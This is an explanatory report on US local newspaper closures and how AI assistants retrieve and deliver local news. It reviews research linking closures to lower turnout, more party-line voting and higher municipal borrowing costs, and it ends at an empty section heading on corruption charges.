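# AI Assistants, Local News and the Incentive to Serve Small Markets

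## What does a local newspaper do, and what does an AI assistant do instead?

A local newspaper covers one town, county or city district: its council, schools, courts, police, businesses and sports teams. For much of the twentieth century, people in the United States usually learned what their local government was doing from such a paper. Thousands of these papers have closed since 2004. Meanwhile, a growing number of people ask AI assistants about the news. An assistant answers questions directly, and may be a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, or the AI summary in a search engine. Whether an assistant can make up for a closed paper depends on which part of the paper's work it would have to replace.

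### Reporting, delivery and deterrence

Original reporting means finding and checking facts that were not public before. For example, a reporter attends a council meeting, notices that a building contract received only one bid, calls the firms that didn't bid and asks the clerk for the paperwork. Much of this work is dull, and most meetings yield a paragraph or nothing, but the reporter has to go anyway because nobody can tell beforehand which one will matter.

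Delivery means getting information to readers in a form they can use. It includes printing and posting the paper, and turning a long budget document into a headline about the property tax. Much of what a paper delivers is already public, such as meeting times, school closures and football fixtures. Because the paper bundles this information with its reporting, someone who buys it for the football also comes across the council story.

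Deterrence is the effect on officials of knowing that someone is watching. A mayor who expects a reporter to check the expenses may keep them modest, which leaves no story to print. Deterrence is therefore hard to observe, and researchers have to infer it from what officials do after a paper closes.

A publication can do some of these three jobs without the others. A free sheet that reprints press releases delivers information without reporting. An investigation behind a paywall may still deter misconduct if its few readers include a prosecutor or a rival candidate. Following a single question through an AI assistant shows that it is mainly a means of delivery.

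### One question, step by step

Suppose a resident types: "What did the council decide about the school?"

The assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text that its developer collected up to some date. The council met last Tuesday, after that date, so the model cannot have learned the result of the vote from its training data. It can still supply background, for instance that in most of the United States an elected school board, separate from the council, runs the schools. Without another source of information, the best answer the assistant can give is that it does not know how the council voted, which is better than a plausible guess.

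The assistant fills the gap with retrieval, which means searching the web and reading pages before it answers. The software turns the resident's question into one or more search queries, adding the town's name (if the conversation or the user's location supplies it) and perhaps a date. A search index returns a ranked list of pages. The software opens some of them and copies passages into the text the model uses to write its answer. Some questions don't trigger a search, but many do. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, counting each question that sends it to the web. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (Free Press Journal, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison.

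The assistant then chooses its sources from only part of the web. A publisher may block AI companies' crawlers or keep its stories behind a paywall. The council may post its minutes as a scanned image that software reads badly. The remaining sources could be a newspaper story, the minutes, a press release from the school district, a resident's angry post, or an article about a town of the same name in another state.

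Finally, the model composes a few sentences from the passages, usually with links. The sentences are equally fluent whether they draw on three reporters' accounts or one press release, and readers may not check the sources. Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Action, Ease & Personalization*, interviewed 53 regular chatbot users in the United States and India for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research organisation. Their interviewees tended to take a link as an assurance of accuracy and rarely felt the need to open it. Measuring how often the answers are right requires testing the assistants themselves.

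If a reporter attended Tuesday's council meeting, the paper can report that the council voted 4–3 to sell the old primary school to a developer, that a second bidder had offered more, and that one councillor used to work for the developer. An assistant can pass all of this on in three sentences, translate it into Spanish and answer follow-up questions. It may well serve a reader in a hurry better than the paper's own website.

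In the other version, nobody comes to report on the meeting. Some weeks later the council posts minutes with a line such as "Item 7, disposal of property, approved 4–3." An assistant can find that line and explain it, which is useful because few residents would have opened the file. If the council also posts a video, software can transcribe it and an assistant can summarize three hours of argument, so some of the work that once required a person in the room no longer does. But the higher offer and the councillor's old job appear in neither the minutes nor the video, and an assistant can't find facts that nobody has written down. A resident could have an AI agent request the bids from the clerk, but the resident would then be doing the reporter's job, and would already have to suspect that there was something to ask about.

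Parts of the United States are now in the second situation most weeks. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), an article from the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, reports that closures in 2026 left five counties along a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois with essentially no local journalism. The regional daily, the *Southern Illinoisan*, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, who used to work there, says of the outlying counties that "no one's getting there routinely".

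An AI assistant cannot report, but it may still deter misconduct by officials a little. An official who knows that any resident can have the minutes searched in seconds may take more care over what goes into them, which could lead to better decisions or just blander minutes. But a resident typing a question at home is less visible to councillors than a reporter in the front row. A newspaper story also reaches many people at once, each of whom knows that the neighbours have probably seen it, whereas an assistant answers one person.

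### How much local news is left

Medill produces the most widely used count of local news outlets in the United States. Its researchers keep a database of newspapers, public broadcasters, ethnic media and digital sites. According to the Local News Initiative's *Methodology*, they assemble it from industry and government sources and check it in several rounds. Medill defines a news desert as a county with no locally based source of news.

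In October 2026 Medill counted 238 US counties as news deserts, about one in thirteen. The total was up 26 from a year earlier, the largest one-year rise in at least five years. The Local News Initiative article reports 170 newspaper closures between July 2025 and August 2026, nearly three a week. Illinois lost 30 papers and Iowa 15. Around 5,400 papers remain, most of them weeklies, down 40% from nearly 9,000 in 2004. The owners of small independent papers were already struggling financially when the price of newsprint rose by nearly 18% in a year, while analysts expected newspaper revenue to fall by about 5%. Traffic to papers' websites has also dropped by 50%, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026).

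Medill found that 75 news outlets had opened in the past year and about 300 over five years, most of them digital. Some of the yearly change in the figures may come from revisions, since a summary of the 2025 edition posted by Claremont McKenna College lists 213 news deserts where the new figures imply 212. Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) explains that Medill added commercial television to its research this year. Counting more kinds of outlet could only lower the number of deserts, so this addition cannot account for the rise.

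The count of news deserts probably understates the loss of reporting, because a county with one weekly and one overworked editor is not a desert. In 2025, another 1,524 counties had only one remaining news source. Counting journalists instead of outlets gives a bleaker picture. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* classes 70% of US counties as severely undercovered. The group campaigns for public support for local journalism, so it has an interest in publishing a high figure, but counting journalists is the better way to measure original reporting because reporting takes people.

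### How many people ask AI for news

More people are using AI for news, but they are still a small minority. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of an annual survey run from Oxford University, found that 10% of respondents across its markets used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It was 18% among the most intensive news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day, so the early users are largely people who already follow the news. Weekly use also varies widely by country. In the 2025 round, which Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues cite, it was 18% in India and 7% in the United States.

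In *News Report 2026* (2026) from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, 21% of UK adults reported using AI tools for news. This does not contradict the Reuters Institute's lower figure of 10%, because Ofcom asks about the past month instead of the past week and prompts people to include news they merely came across. Far more people use chatbots for other things, and two thirds of UK adults use them at all, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

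Cohen's *A Different Path on Local News*, an early 2026 issue of OpenAI's newsletter, reports that ChatGPT receives about 1 million prompts a week about local news. Most concerned community events and local businesses, crime and emergencies, or legislation, courts and public policy. When a winter storm hit in January, the share of prompts about weather, disasters and school closures more than quadrupled. Cohen concedes that the service depends on local journalists still reporting the news.

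A million local-news prompts a week is a small share of ChatGPT's total use. In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That comes to 17.5 billion a week, of which a million is about one in 17,500. OpenAI does not say that every local-news prompt came from the United States, but if they all did, the fairer total would be the 330 million US prompts a day that TechRound reports, and the share would be one in 2,300.

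Both fractions are rough and probably too high, because the total is older than the local-news count. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a vendor's running tally, still lists 2.5 billion as the latest total OpenAI has disclosed. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when OpenAI disclosed that total and 1.2 billion by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The local-news count falls between those dates.

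A larger difficulty is that OpenAI has not published how it decides which prompts count as local news. "Why has my water bill gone up?" may be about the council's biggest decision of the year, but OpenAI might classify it as household finance. The figure also leaves out other companies' assistants, including the AI summaries in Google's results. Even a small share of prompts could have a large effect on a town. A million prompts a week, spread evenly over every US county, would be about 320 per county, and in a rural county those could come from a noticeable fraction of the people who follow local affairs. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, or whether the people asking had a paper they could have read instead.

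### Some economics and one statistical method

A fixed cost stays the same however many people are served. Suppose a reporter costs $60,000 a year. That is $30 per household in a town with 2,000 households, and 30 cents per household in a city with 200,000. The marginal cost, the cost of serving one more person, is close to zero for a news website and small for an assistant. The cost of original reporting is nearly all fixed, so small places have trouble paying for it.

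An external benefit of news is a gain to people who neither buy nor read it. Say the reporter's story stops the council from overpaying for a roof by $200,000. Each of the 2,000 households is $100 better off, including those that have never bought a copy, while the paper might gain a few subscriptions. A paper can therefore go bankrupt even when its value to the town is several times what it costs to run.

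So far, people mostly say they use AI in addition to their other news sources, not as a substitute for them. None of the 53 people whom Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues interviewed relied on chatbots alone to learn what was happening, and Ofcom found that only 5% of UK adults get news solely through online intermediaries, which include social media and search engines as well as AI. But both findings rely on people's own accounts, and the interviewers recruited only people who keep up with current events. Someone whose local paper has just closed has fewer other sources to use alongside AI. An assistant can also replace the paper for readers while still depending on its reporting, in which case each reader who switches may weaken the paper that the assistant needs for later answers.

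To find out what a closure does to a town, researchers often use difference-in-differences. This method compares the change over time in places hit by an event with the change in similar places that were not. Here is an invented example with turnout in local elections:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns whose paper closed | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Towns that kept their paper | 42% | 40% | −2 points |

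Turnout fell by five points in towns that lost their paper and by two points in towns where no paper closed, so the estimated effect of a closure is a three-point drop.

The calculation assumes that turnout in both groups would have moved in parallel without the closures. That assumption fails if, say, a factory shut down and drove away both the paper's advertisers and the town's most regular voters. Researchers therefore check whether turnout in the two groups moved in parallel before the closures, which makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it. The method is harder to apply to AI assistants because ChatGPT reached every US county at the same time, leaving no group of places without it. A study can compare counties with higher and lower use, but they are likely to differ in age, income and education as well.

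## Do fewer people vote when local news disappears?

Turnout probably falls, though only slightly in the elections where researchers have measured it best. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, turnout fell by about one percentage point when a US county lost its only daily paper. The effect may be larger in local elections, where voters have few other ways to find out who is running, but there is less evidence for this.

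A newspaper could raise turnout just by reminding people that an election is coming. It also reports what the candidates propose and what the incumbents have done, and people who know more about an election are more likely to vote in it. An AI assistant can give the date of a school board election, but people who don't know about the election are unlikely to ask for it.

### The closure of the *Cincinnati Post*

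The *Cincinnati Post* printed its last edition on December 31, 2007. It sold about 27,000 copies a day, while the city's other daily, the *Enquirer*, sold 200,000. But the *Post* published more than 80% of the two papers' local stories about the suburbs across the river in northern Kentucky. *Do Newspapers Matter?* (Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido, 2009) compared elections in 48 Kentucky towns before and after the *Post* closed.

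Most papers close because business is bad, and the same bad conditions may affect turnout. But the *Post* closed on the last day of 2007, a date set in a 1977 contract with the *Enquirer*. The contract was a joint operating agreement, which lets struggling rivals combine their business operations and charge monopoly prices if they keep separate newsrooms. Of 21 other such agreements that had ended, 17 ended early because the owners no longer found two papers profitable, but this one ran until it expired. A bad year in one suburb therefore can't explain the timing. Other explanations remain possible, because the *Enquirer*'s owner announced in 2004 that it would not renew, and the *Post*'s owner might have carried on if the suburbs had boomed.

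All 48 towns lost the same paper, so Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido had no unaffected towns to compare them with. They counted the stories about each town in the two papers and calculated the *Post*'s share. If the closure mattered, politics should have changed most where that share was highest. Kentucky towns hold their elections on the same day as national ones, so they estimated turnout from the number of people who filled in the local part of the ballot.

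The last column of the table compares a town with another that was about ten percentage points less reliant on the *Post*. The "before" figures for incumbents are from 2006, and all the others are from 2004.

| | Average before | Average in 2008 | Estimated effect of the closure in the more reliant town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats won by incumbents | 63% | 73% | 16 to 19 points higher |
| Candidates per seat | 1.41 | 1.36 | about 0.1 lower |
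| Campaign spending per candidate | $303 | $241 | about $500 lower |
| Voters in local races, per town | 1,610 | 1,700 | 1% to 8% lower |

The average number of voters rose because Barack Obama's first presidential campaign drew unusually many people to the polls, but the increase was smaller where the *Post* had dominated.

The directions of the effects in the table are more believable than their sizes. Most of the estimates are not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them. The estimate for incumbents implies that closing the *Post* would raise their share of seats by more than 100 percentage points in a town that relied on it entirely, which is impossible. The estimated fall in spending is larger than the average candidate's budget, partly because many candidates spent nothing.

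The results for incumbents and candidates also depend on giving larger towns more weight. When Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido counted every town equally, both effects changed sign, mainly because of nine places with about 200 adults or fewer. They suspect that voters in places that small already know the candidates as neighbours. If so, losing a paper may harm elections less in a village than in a town of several thousand.

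The *Enquirer* tried to fill the gap, increasing its stories about a town by roughly 17% to 25% for every ten points of coverage that the *Post* had provided. Elections in those towns still became less competitive. The *Enquirer* had started from a low base, with about 24 stories on the average town in 2006 compared with 161 in the *Post*, and a count of stories does not measure their quality.

Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido later added the 2010 elections to their analysis. *Do Newspapers Matter?* (2011), a digest of that work from the Minneapolis Fed, where Schulhofer-Wohl was an economist, reports that turnout was still depressed nearly three years after the closure, though the effects on candidates, spending and incumbents had diminished. The digest also includes an estimate that the closure cut the number of voters by 59% to 92% in a town that the *Post* alone covered, compared with a town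 that it did not cover. But every town in the data got at least 55% of its stories from the *Post* in 2004, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond what the researchers observed.

### Openings and closings since 1869

One closure cannot show what usually happens. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2009) tracked every general-interest English-language daily in the United States from 1869 to 2004. The number of papers in a county rose between consecutive presidential elections in 3,913 cases and fell in 3,303. They compared the change in turnout in each of those counties with the change in other counties in the same state over the same years.

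The researchers focused on the period before 1930, when newspapers had little competition as a source of political news. One additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points in both presidential and congressional elections. A county's first newspaper raised it by 1.0 point, while second and third newspapers had smaller effects that they could not consistently distinguish from zero. Closings appeared to lower turnout by as much as openings raised it.

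A county's first daily newspaper also raised the share of eligible voters who read any daily by 25 percentage points. Dividing the one-point rise in turnout by the rise in readership suggests that reading a paper made a person about four percentage points more likely to vote. Gentzkow and colleagues cite research in which an average rainy election day cut turnout by 0.12 points, about an eighth of the effect of losing a county's only paper. In a county with 20,000 eligible voters, a one-point drop in turnout means 200 fewer people vote.

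Because a county's first paper affects turnout more than later ones do, a closure may hardly change turnout in a county that had three papers. The one-point figure is more relevant to counties that become news deserts, but it is old and covers only dailies, while most surviving US papers are weeklies.

The effect on presidential turnout fell to almost exactly zero in the television era (1956 to 2004), when people could learn about presidential candidates without a newspaper. The effect on congressional turnout appears to have lasted, though the estimates for those decades are imprecise. Research by Jeffery Mondak that Gentzkow and colleagues cite similarly found that during a 1992 newspaper strike in Pittsburgh, residents knew substantially less about the congressional campaign but no less about the presidential one.

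Council and school board elections get even less outside coverage than races for Congress, so one would expect the loss of local news to reduce turnout more in those elections. Gentzkow and colleagues could not test this because their data don't include local elections.

### Local television news in Spanish

The clearest evidence about local news in a minority language comes from places that gained it. The number of US metropolitan areas with local television news in Spanish rose from 14 in 1994 to 25 in 2002. Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel (2008), in *Media Markets and Localism*, matched the arrival of these programmes with about 230,000 responses to a national survey that asks people whether they voted.

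They simultaneously compared Hispanic residents to non-Hispanic residents of the same area, years with Spanish-language news to years without it, and presidential elections to the elections in between. If the programmes mattered, Hispanic turnout should have risen mostly in non-presidential years, when local news has more to add. If Hispanic residents of these cities were simply becoming more interested in politics, turnout should have risen in both kinds of year.

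The first pattern fits the data better. In areas that gained Spanish-language news, Hispanic turnout rose by about nine or ten points between non-presidential elections, depending on when the programmes arrived. It rose by 3.5 points in areas without such news and fell by 2 points in areas that had always had it. Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel's simplest estimate of the effect was 8.2 points, and their estimate after adjusting for income, education, age and the size of the Hispanic population was 5.1. Their 2006 draft gave a range of 5 to 10 points relative to non-Hispanic turnout. They found no significant increase in presidential years and no effect on non-Hispanic residents, who hardly watched the programmes.

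An effect of five points or more is far larger than any Gentzkow and colleagues found. One reason may be that Spanish-speaking viewers had few good alternatives. In 2004 only 2.5% of English-language election stories mentioned Hispanic issues, compared with 31% of those in Spanish. Once local news came in Spanish, the share of Hispanic residents who watched any rose by less than two points and the average number of half-hours watched fell, so the gain in turnout seems to have come from more relevant programmes rather than more viewing.

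The stations did original reporting and also broadcast information that was already public. In Los Angeles and New York, for instance, they told viewers more about where to vote and how to register than English-language stations did. An AI assistant could provide that information in Spanish without sending anyone to report. The study cannot show how much of the rise in turnout came from this information and how much from the stations' own reporting.

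There are other reasons for caution. The "local" elections in the study are US midterm elections, which fill seats in Congress as well as local offices. In a separate survey, registered Hispanic voters in areas with Spanish-language news were no more likely than those elsewhere to say that they usually voted in local elections. Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel infer that stations did not pick areas where interest in politics was already high, but one might also have expected the programmes to increase reported voting. In the same survey, people who watched more Spanish-language local news did report voting more often in local elections, though not in national ones.

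The programmes also reached mainly large communities. Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel estimate that an area needed at least 350,000 Hispanic residents before it was more likely than not to have local news in Spanish. Smaller communities seldom had enough viewers to cover the fixed cost of a newsroom.

### Voting for the party

Losing a paper may also change how people vote. Someone who knows that the local Republican senator saved a hospital may split the ticket, voting for that senator and for a Democratic president. Without that knowledge, the party label is the easiest thing to go by.

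*Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior*, by Darr, Hitt and Dunaway, examined split-ticket voting in the 2012 US elections. It matched 66 counties that had lost a daily or weekly paper since 2009 with counties in the same state that were similar in age, race, income, education, partisanship and broadband access. For each county, it measured the gap between Obama's share of the vote and the Democratic Senate candidate's. If Obama won 52% and the Senate candidate 55%, the gap is three points. The gap was 1.9 points smaller in counties that had lost a paper.

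The measure misses much individual ticket-splitting, because the gap is zero whenever equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans cross over. Darr and colleagues also could not compare counties before and after a closure, because most of their closure counties had no Senate race in 2008. As a check, they looked at 25 counties that lost a paper in 2013 or 2014. Those closures came too late to affect the 2012 vote, and the counties showed no similar difference that year. The researchers also calculated that an overlooked factor would have to roughly double the odds of a closure to explain away the result.

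Voters in the closure counties were no more likely to leave the Senate race blank. Darr and colleagues think people probably turned to national news, which is full of party conflict, but they had no data on what anyone read. They concede the blank ballots are weak evidence, since a voter who knows less about the candidates may still complete the ballot by picking a party.

German data show more directly what readers did when they lost a local paper. Ellger, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Local Newspaper Decline and Political Polarization*, combined a record of every German local newspaper from 1980 to 2009 with election results and an annual survey that reached more than 670,000 people in total. After a closure, about two in 100 people in the county started reading a national paper. *Bild*, a sensational tabloid, gained readers, while the three more serious national dailies did not.

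The combined vote share of smaller parties, mainly the Greens and the Left, rose by 0.6 percentage points. A closing paper had reached only about 15% of households, so if the whole effect came through its former readers, about one in 25 of them changed their vote. Ellger and colleagues also measured polarization as the spread of the vote along a left–right scale, which is zero when all parties hold the same position and grows as votes move towards the extremes. Polarization increased by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the effects kept growing for about eight years. They were more than twice as large where only one or two local papers remained as where three or more did.

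Part of this may come from the difference between eastern and western Germany. When Ellger and colleagues allowed the two regions to follow separate trends, the effect on small parties fell by half to 0.3 points. The effects were also concentrated before 2000. Estimates for later elections are close to zero, which may reflect the internet and falling readership, but they cover only two federal elections. The surveys of reading habits and the election results concern different people, so the move to *Bild* is a plausible but unproven explanation for the change in voting.

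Closures seem to have kept US voters closer to one party's candidates and moved some German voters away from the two biggest parties. Both changes could come from people reading less local news and more national news. Ellger and colleagues found no change in split-ticket voting in Germany, possibly because voters there already choose mainly by party. More recently, *Partisanship in Context* (Li and Wagner, 2026) compared people in otherwise similar US counties with more and less access to local papers. It linked the differences in access to how much people choose partisan news and believe political falsehoods that suit their own side.

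### Papers that shrink without closing

A town can lose much of its reporting while its paper stays open. In *News Hole*, Hayes and Lawless (2021) examined fifteen years of reporting in more than 200 US papers and argue that cuts in staff and political coverage have played a key role in the decline of local civic engagement. Coverage and engagement both fell nationwide, so comparing places with deep and shallow cuts is more informative than looking at the national trend. A study of 11 California papers, excerpted by Nieman Lab, made that comparison and found that cities where newsrooms shrank fastest had less competitive mayoral elections. The evidence that turnout also fell was only suggestive, as one might expect with 11 papers.

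Voters also seem to know less where coverage is thinner. Rebuild Local News' *Research on Local News* describes a study of places where political coverage declined between 2010 and 2014. Residents became less likely to know who represented them in Congress or to have an opinion of their representative. This supports the idea that newspapers affect turnout by informing people, though it doesn't show how many people didn't vote as a result.

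### Could something else explain the drop?

Before 1930, population change probably hid part of a newspaper's effect on turnout. Papers tended to open where the population was growing, and newcomers vote less than settled residents, so turnout was drifting down before a paper opened and then jumped when it did. By the same reasoning, a county that loses its more mobile residents should have higher turnout, which would hide part of the damage from a closure. This argument is weaker for a town today that is losing its main employer, its high school and its paper in the same decade, because the town's decline may explain the loss of both its paper and its voters.

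Gentzkow and colleagues also checked trade, legal and financial papers, which opened and closed for much the same economic reasons as ordinary dailies but carried little politics. These papers' openings and closings had no significant effect on turnout. Ellger and colleagues compared German counties over the two elections before a closure and found that they had followed parallel trends.

It seems unlikely that many papers fail because people have already lost interest in politics and don't want to read about the council. Close presidential races raised turnout in the historical US data without affecting when papers opened or closed. *Local elections do not increase local news demand*, a 2023 paper, reports that traffic to newspaper websites stayed largely stable around local elections and dipped slightly the month after. If even an election brings a paper so few extra readers, a gradual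 loss of interest in politics probably doesn't drive away enough of them to bankrupt it.

Differences between elections are harder to account for. The Cincinnati study compares 2004 with 2008, and Obama's candidacy may have affected voting in some suburbs more than others. Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido adjusted for the share of young and Black residents, but with 48 towns they could not adjust for much else. Small samples also give noisy estimates, and only the large ones pass a test of statistical significance, so the results that attract attention are often too big.

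A larger and newer US study partly addresses the problem of size. *Local News Deserts and Community Social Capital Erosion* (2026) follows counties from 1990 to 2016 with a difference-in-differences design. It reports lower turnout, greater polarization, and more property and victimless crime after the loss of local papers. The paper's explanation is that newspapers strengthen informal social pressure to follow norms. But a collapsing local economy could also produce more crime, lower turnout and fewer newspapers, so the crime result is a reason to check carefully whether the counties were comparable. The data also predate ChatGPT and the most recent closures.

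### Conflicting results from Europe

Ellger and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of newspaper closures on turnout in Germany. They cite research by Julia Cagé in which turnout in French local elections rose by 0.3 percentage points when a newspaper closed. In Italy, by contrast, Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio found in *Meet the Press* (2014) that new papers raised turnout in municipal elections in medium-sized and large cities between 1993 and 2010.

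Some of these results may differ because losing one of several papers doesn't have the same effect as losing the only one. When one of several closes, the remaining papers may gain readers and advertising, and could use the money for better reporting. This fits the small effects of second and third papers in the United States, but not the Italian finding that later papers also mattered.

The results for incumbents conflict too. Incumbents won more often in Kentucky after a paper closed, but Italian mayors were more likely to be re-elected after one opened. Both could be true, because coverage exposes bad mayors and gives challengers publicity, but it also makes the incumbent's name familiar and can bring credit for good work. Drago and colleagues found that city governments became more efficient when papers opened, so voters may have had good reason to keep their mayors. Gentzkow and colleagues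 found no clear effect on incumbents in either direction.

### Which effects are best established

The turnout effect of a county's first daily paper has the best support, because it is based on thousands of newspaper openings and closings and passed the check against non-political papers. One percentage point is a reasonable estimate for the period before radio. Applying that estimate to presidential elections now would be a mistake, and nobody has measured the effect on turnout for a council election in a county that has just lost its last weekly.

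There is also good evidence that local news matters more when national news pays little attention to the contest. The Spanish-language television study and the later decades of the newspaper data both support this, though they cover different media and voters. The five-to-ten-point effect for Hispanic voters is a less certain guide to what happens when local news closes, because it was measured when news arrived in communities that had been poorly served.

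The evidence that fewer people run for office is weaker. It comes mainly from 48 Kentucky towns, where the effect faded within three years, with some support from the California mayoral races. Closures probably push some voters towards national party politics, but the American estimate comes from a single election and the German effect had disappeared by the 2000s. Whether incumbents gain or lose is still unsettled.

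## Does government become more corrupt or costly when local reporting ends?

After a US county loses a daily paper, its local governments pay slightly more to borrow, and federal prosecutors bring more corruption charges in the surrounding district. The effect on borrowing costs is better established. The rise in charges probably reflects more corruption, but charges also depend on what investigators find.

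### How reporting restrains officials

Local reporting deters officials from wrongdoing and helps voters remove those who misbehave. It also helps investors learn whether a city manages its money well, so a city with good coverage may be able to borrow more cheaply.

*Financing dies in darkness* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) describes the case of Bell, a city of about 37,000 people near Los Angeles that lost its local paper in the late 1990s. The city manager's salary rose from $72,000 in 1993 to $787,637 in 2010, and the police chief earned 50% more than the chief in Los Angeles. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the salaries in July 2010. Two months later prosecutors charged eight officials, alleging that they had stolen $5.5 million.

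Bell residents had wondered for years how their officials could afford to live so well, and some tried to interest the media. According to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, officials approved the raises at public meetings, but the full figures came out only when reporters asked for the contracts. A suspicious resident might now get the figures sooner by having an AI assistant draft that request. We can't tell from Bell how much a closure matters, though, because the manager's regular raises began while the city still had a paper.

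### What lenders charge after a closure

Cities, counties and school districts borrow by selling bonds, and they pay investors interest until they repay the debt. Riskier borrowers pay higher interest rates. Gao and colleagues compared bonds from 204 counties that lost a daily paper between 1996 and 2015 with bonds from counties that did not.

The table shows the average gap between the interest rate on new local bonds and the rate on equivalent risk-free bonds, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The gap can be negative because investors pay no federal tax on interest from the local bonds. "After" starts three years after the closure because this market reacts slowly to new information.

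| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties that lost a daily | −26.4 | 15.7 | +42.1 |
| Matched counties that did not | −24.5 | 12.1 | +36.6 |

The gap rose in both groups, but by 5.5 basis points more where a daily newspaper had closed. Gao and colleagues still estimated a difference of 5.5 basis points after adjusting for each bond's size, maturity and credit rating, and for the county's population, income and employment.

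The increase was about 11 basis points for revenue bonds, which a borrower repays from the income of one project, such as a hospital. States do little to regulate these bonds, so a reporter's scrutiny may matter more. For general obligation bonds, which local taxes back, the increase was about 2 basis points and could easily have been chance. Gao and colleagues give a range of 5 to 11 basis points in their summary, where 5 is the average for all bonds and 11 is the figure for revenue bonds.

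The average bond issue in the study raised about $65 million. An extra 10 basis points (0.1%) on that amount would cost $65,000 a year, roughly one reporter's salary, or $650,000 over ten years. An extra 5.5 basis points would cost about $360,000 over the same period. A county's governments may have several loans.

A regional recession could close papers and worry lenders at the same time. To check this, Gao and colleagues paired each county that lost a paper with a neighbour of similar population that had its own. Interest rates rose by 6.4 basis points in the counties that lost a paper and did not change significantly in their neighbours, a difference of 7.3 basis points. Rates on revenue bonds rose by 10.3 basis points after a closure in counties that had three papers or fewer, but did not change significantly in counties that had four or more.

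Many of these "closures" were cutbacks or mergers. Of the 296 papers that dropped out of the data, 152 had cut back to fewer than four days a week and 59 had merged with another paper. Rates rose by a statistically insignificant 3.2 points after mergers, compared with 8.3 points after other closures. One plausible reason is that some reporters keep their jobs in a merger.

### Craigslist as an outside shock

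One county may lose a factory, and then its newspaper, while a neighbouring county loses neither. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for something that closed papers without otherwise affecting local finances. They chose Craigslist, a classified advertising website that spread across the country city by city and took revenue from newspapers.

Craigslist probably went to prosperous cities first, so the researchers left those cities out and studied the counties around them. Craigslist's arrival in a city raised the probability of a newspaper closure by 9.6 percentage points in counties within 30 miles. The researchers then estimated how much interest rates rose with the closures that Craigslist had made more likely. Multiplying the two estimates gives a rate increase of 4.2 basis points, or 6.1 when they included counties up to 90 miles away.

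In the Craigslist test, the site's arrival raised interest rates by an average of four to six basis points across all the counties nearby, most of which kept their papers. Gao and colleagues present this as the effect of a closure and as close to their main result, but their estimate for a closure itself is 44 to 61 basis points, about eight to eleven times the main result. An effect that large is hard to believe, because it is at least as large as the study's average gap between top-rated bonds and bonds just below investment grade. Craigslist may also have weakened papers that stayed open, or reached places that differed in other ways. The test supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

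### Waste or uncertainty?

Lenders may charge more because governments waste more money or because lenders know less about the borrower. There is some evidence for both explanations. After a closure, governments were about three percentage points more likely to negotiate a bond sale with one buyer instead of taking competing bids, which usually costs more. They were also more likely to refinance bonds early, which usually loses money. The prices at which investors traded newly issued bonds also varied by about 5% more, which suggests investors were less sure what the bonds were worth.

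Gao and colleagues also report that county government's share of all local wages was 1.3 percentage points higher after a closure, or about $1.4 million in the median county. Taxes were $85 higher per resident and the annual deficit was $53 higher. These figures are weaker evidence because the researchers compared counties in the same year without removing lasting differences between them. Government's share of wages also rises when a private employer leaves the county, even if the government hasn't hired anyone.

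### From $650,000 to $1.1 billion

The advocacy group Rebuild Local News estimates that the shortage of local news costs US local governments $1.1 billion a year in extra interest, or $38 for each household in what it calls a news desert. Dermot Murphy, who co-wrote the bond study, also co-wrote this estimate.

Colorado's governments, for example, sold $13.89 billion of bonds in 2025. Because 31.5% of the state's people live in news deserts, the group attributes $4.38 billion of the sales to those places. It multiplies this by 11, the average life of a bond in years, to get $48.2 billion of outstanding debt. An extra 8.6 basis points of interest on that debt comes to $41.5 million a year.

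The 8.6 points are a weighted average of 11 points for revenue bonds and 5 for general obligation bonds. But the 2020 study's estimate for general obligation bonds was about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Setting the general obligation estimate to zero would cut the national total to about $840 million.

A larger problem is that the group applies the cost of losing a daily paper mostly to counties that had no daily to begin with. It counts about 2,000 news deserts, compared with 238 in Medill's count, because it relies on a directory of daily papers and treats a county with only a weekly as a desert. Some 1,863 counties had no daily at any time between 1996 and 2015, and Gao and colleagues left them out of their study. Those counties may well pay more to borrow, but the bond study can't show that.

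It is also unclear whether new reporting would recover the money. In the 42 counties that gained a daily newspaper, interest rates fell by only one basis point, which was not statistically significant, though most of the new papers were small. Rebuild Local News notes that its total leaves out understaffed papers, higher taxes and corruption, so the full cost of lost reporting could be higher than $1.1 billion. It also concedes that newer digital outlets may now do some of the lost papers' work. The estimate shows how a few basis points add up across a very large debt, but it is too uncertain to use in a budget.

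### Federal corruption charges

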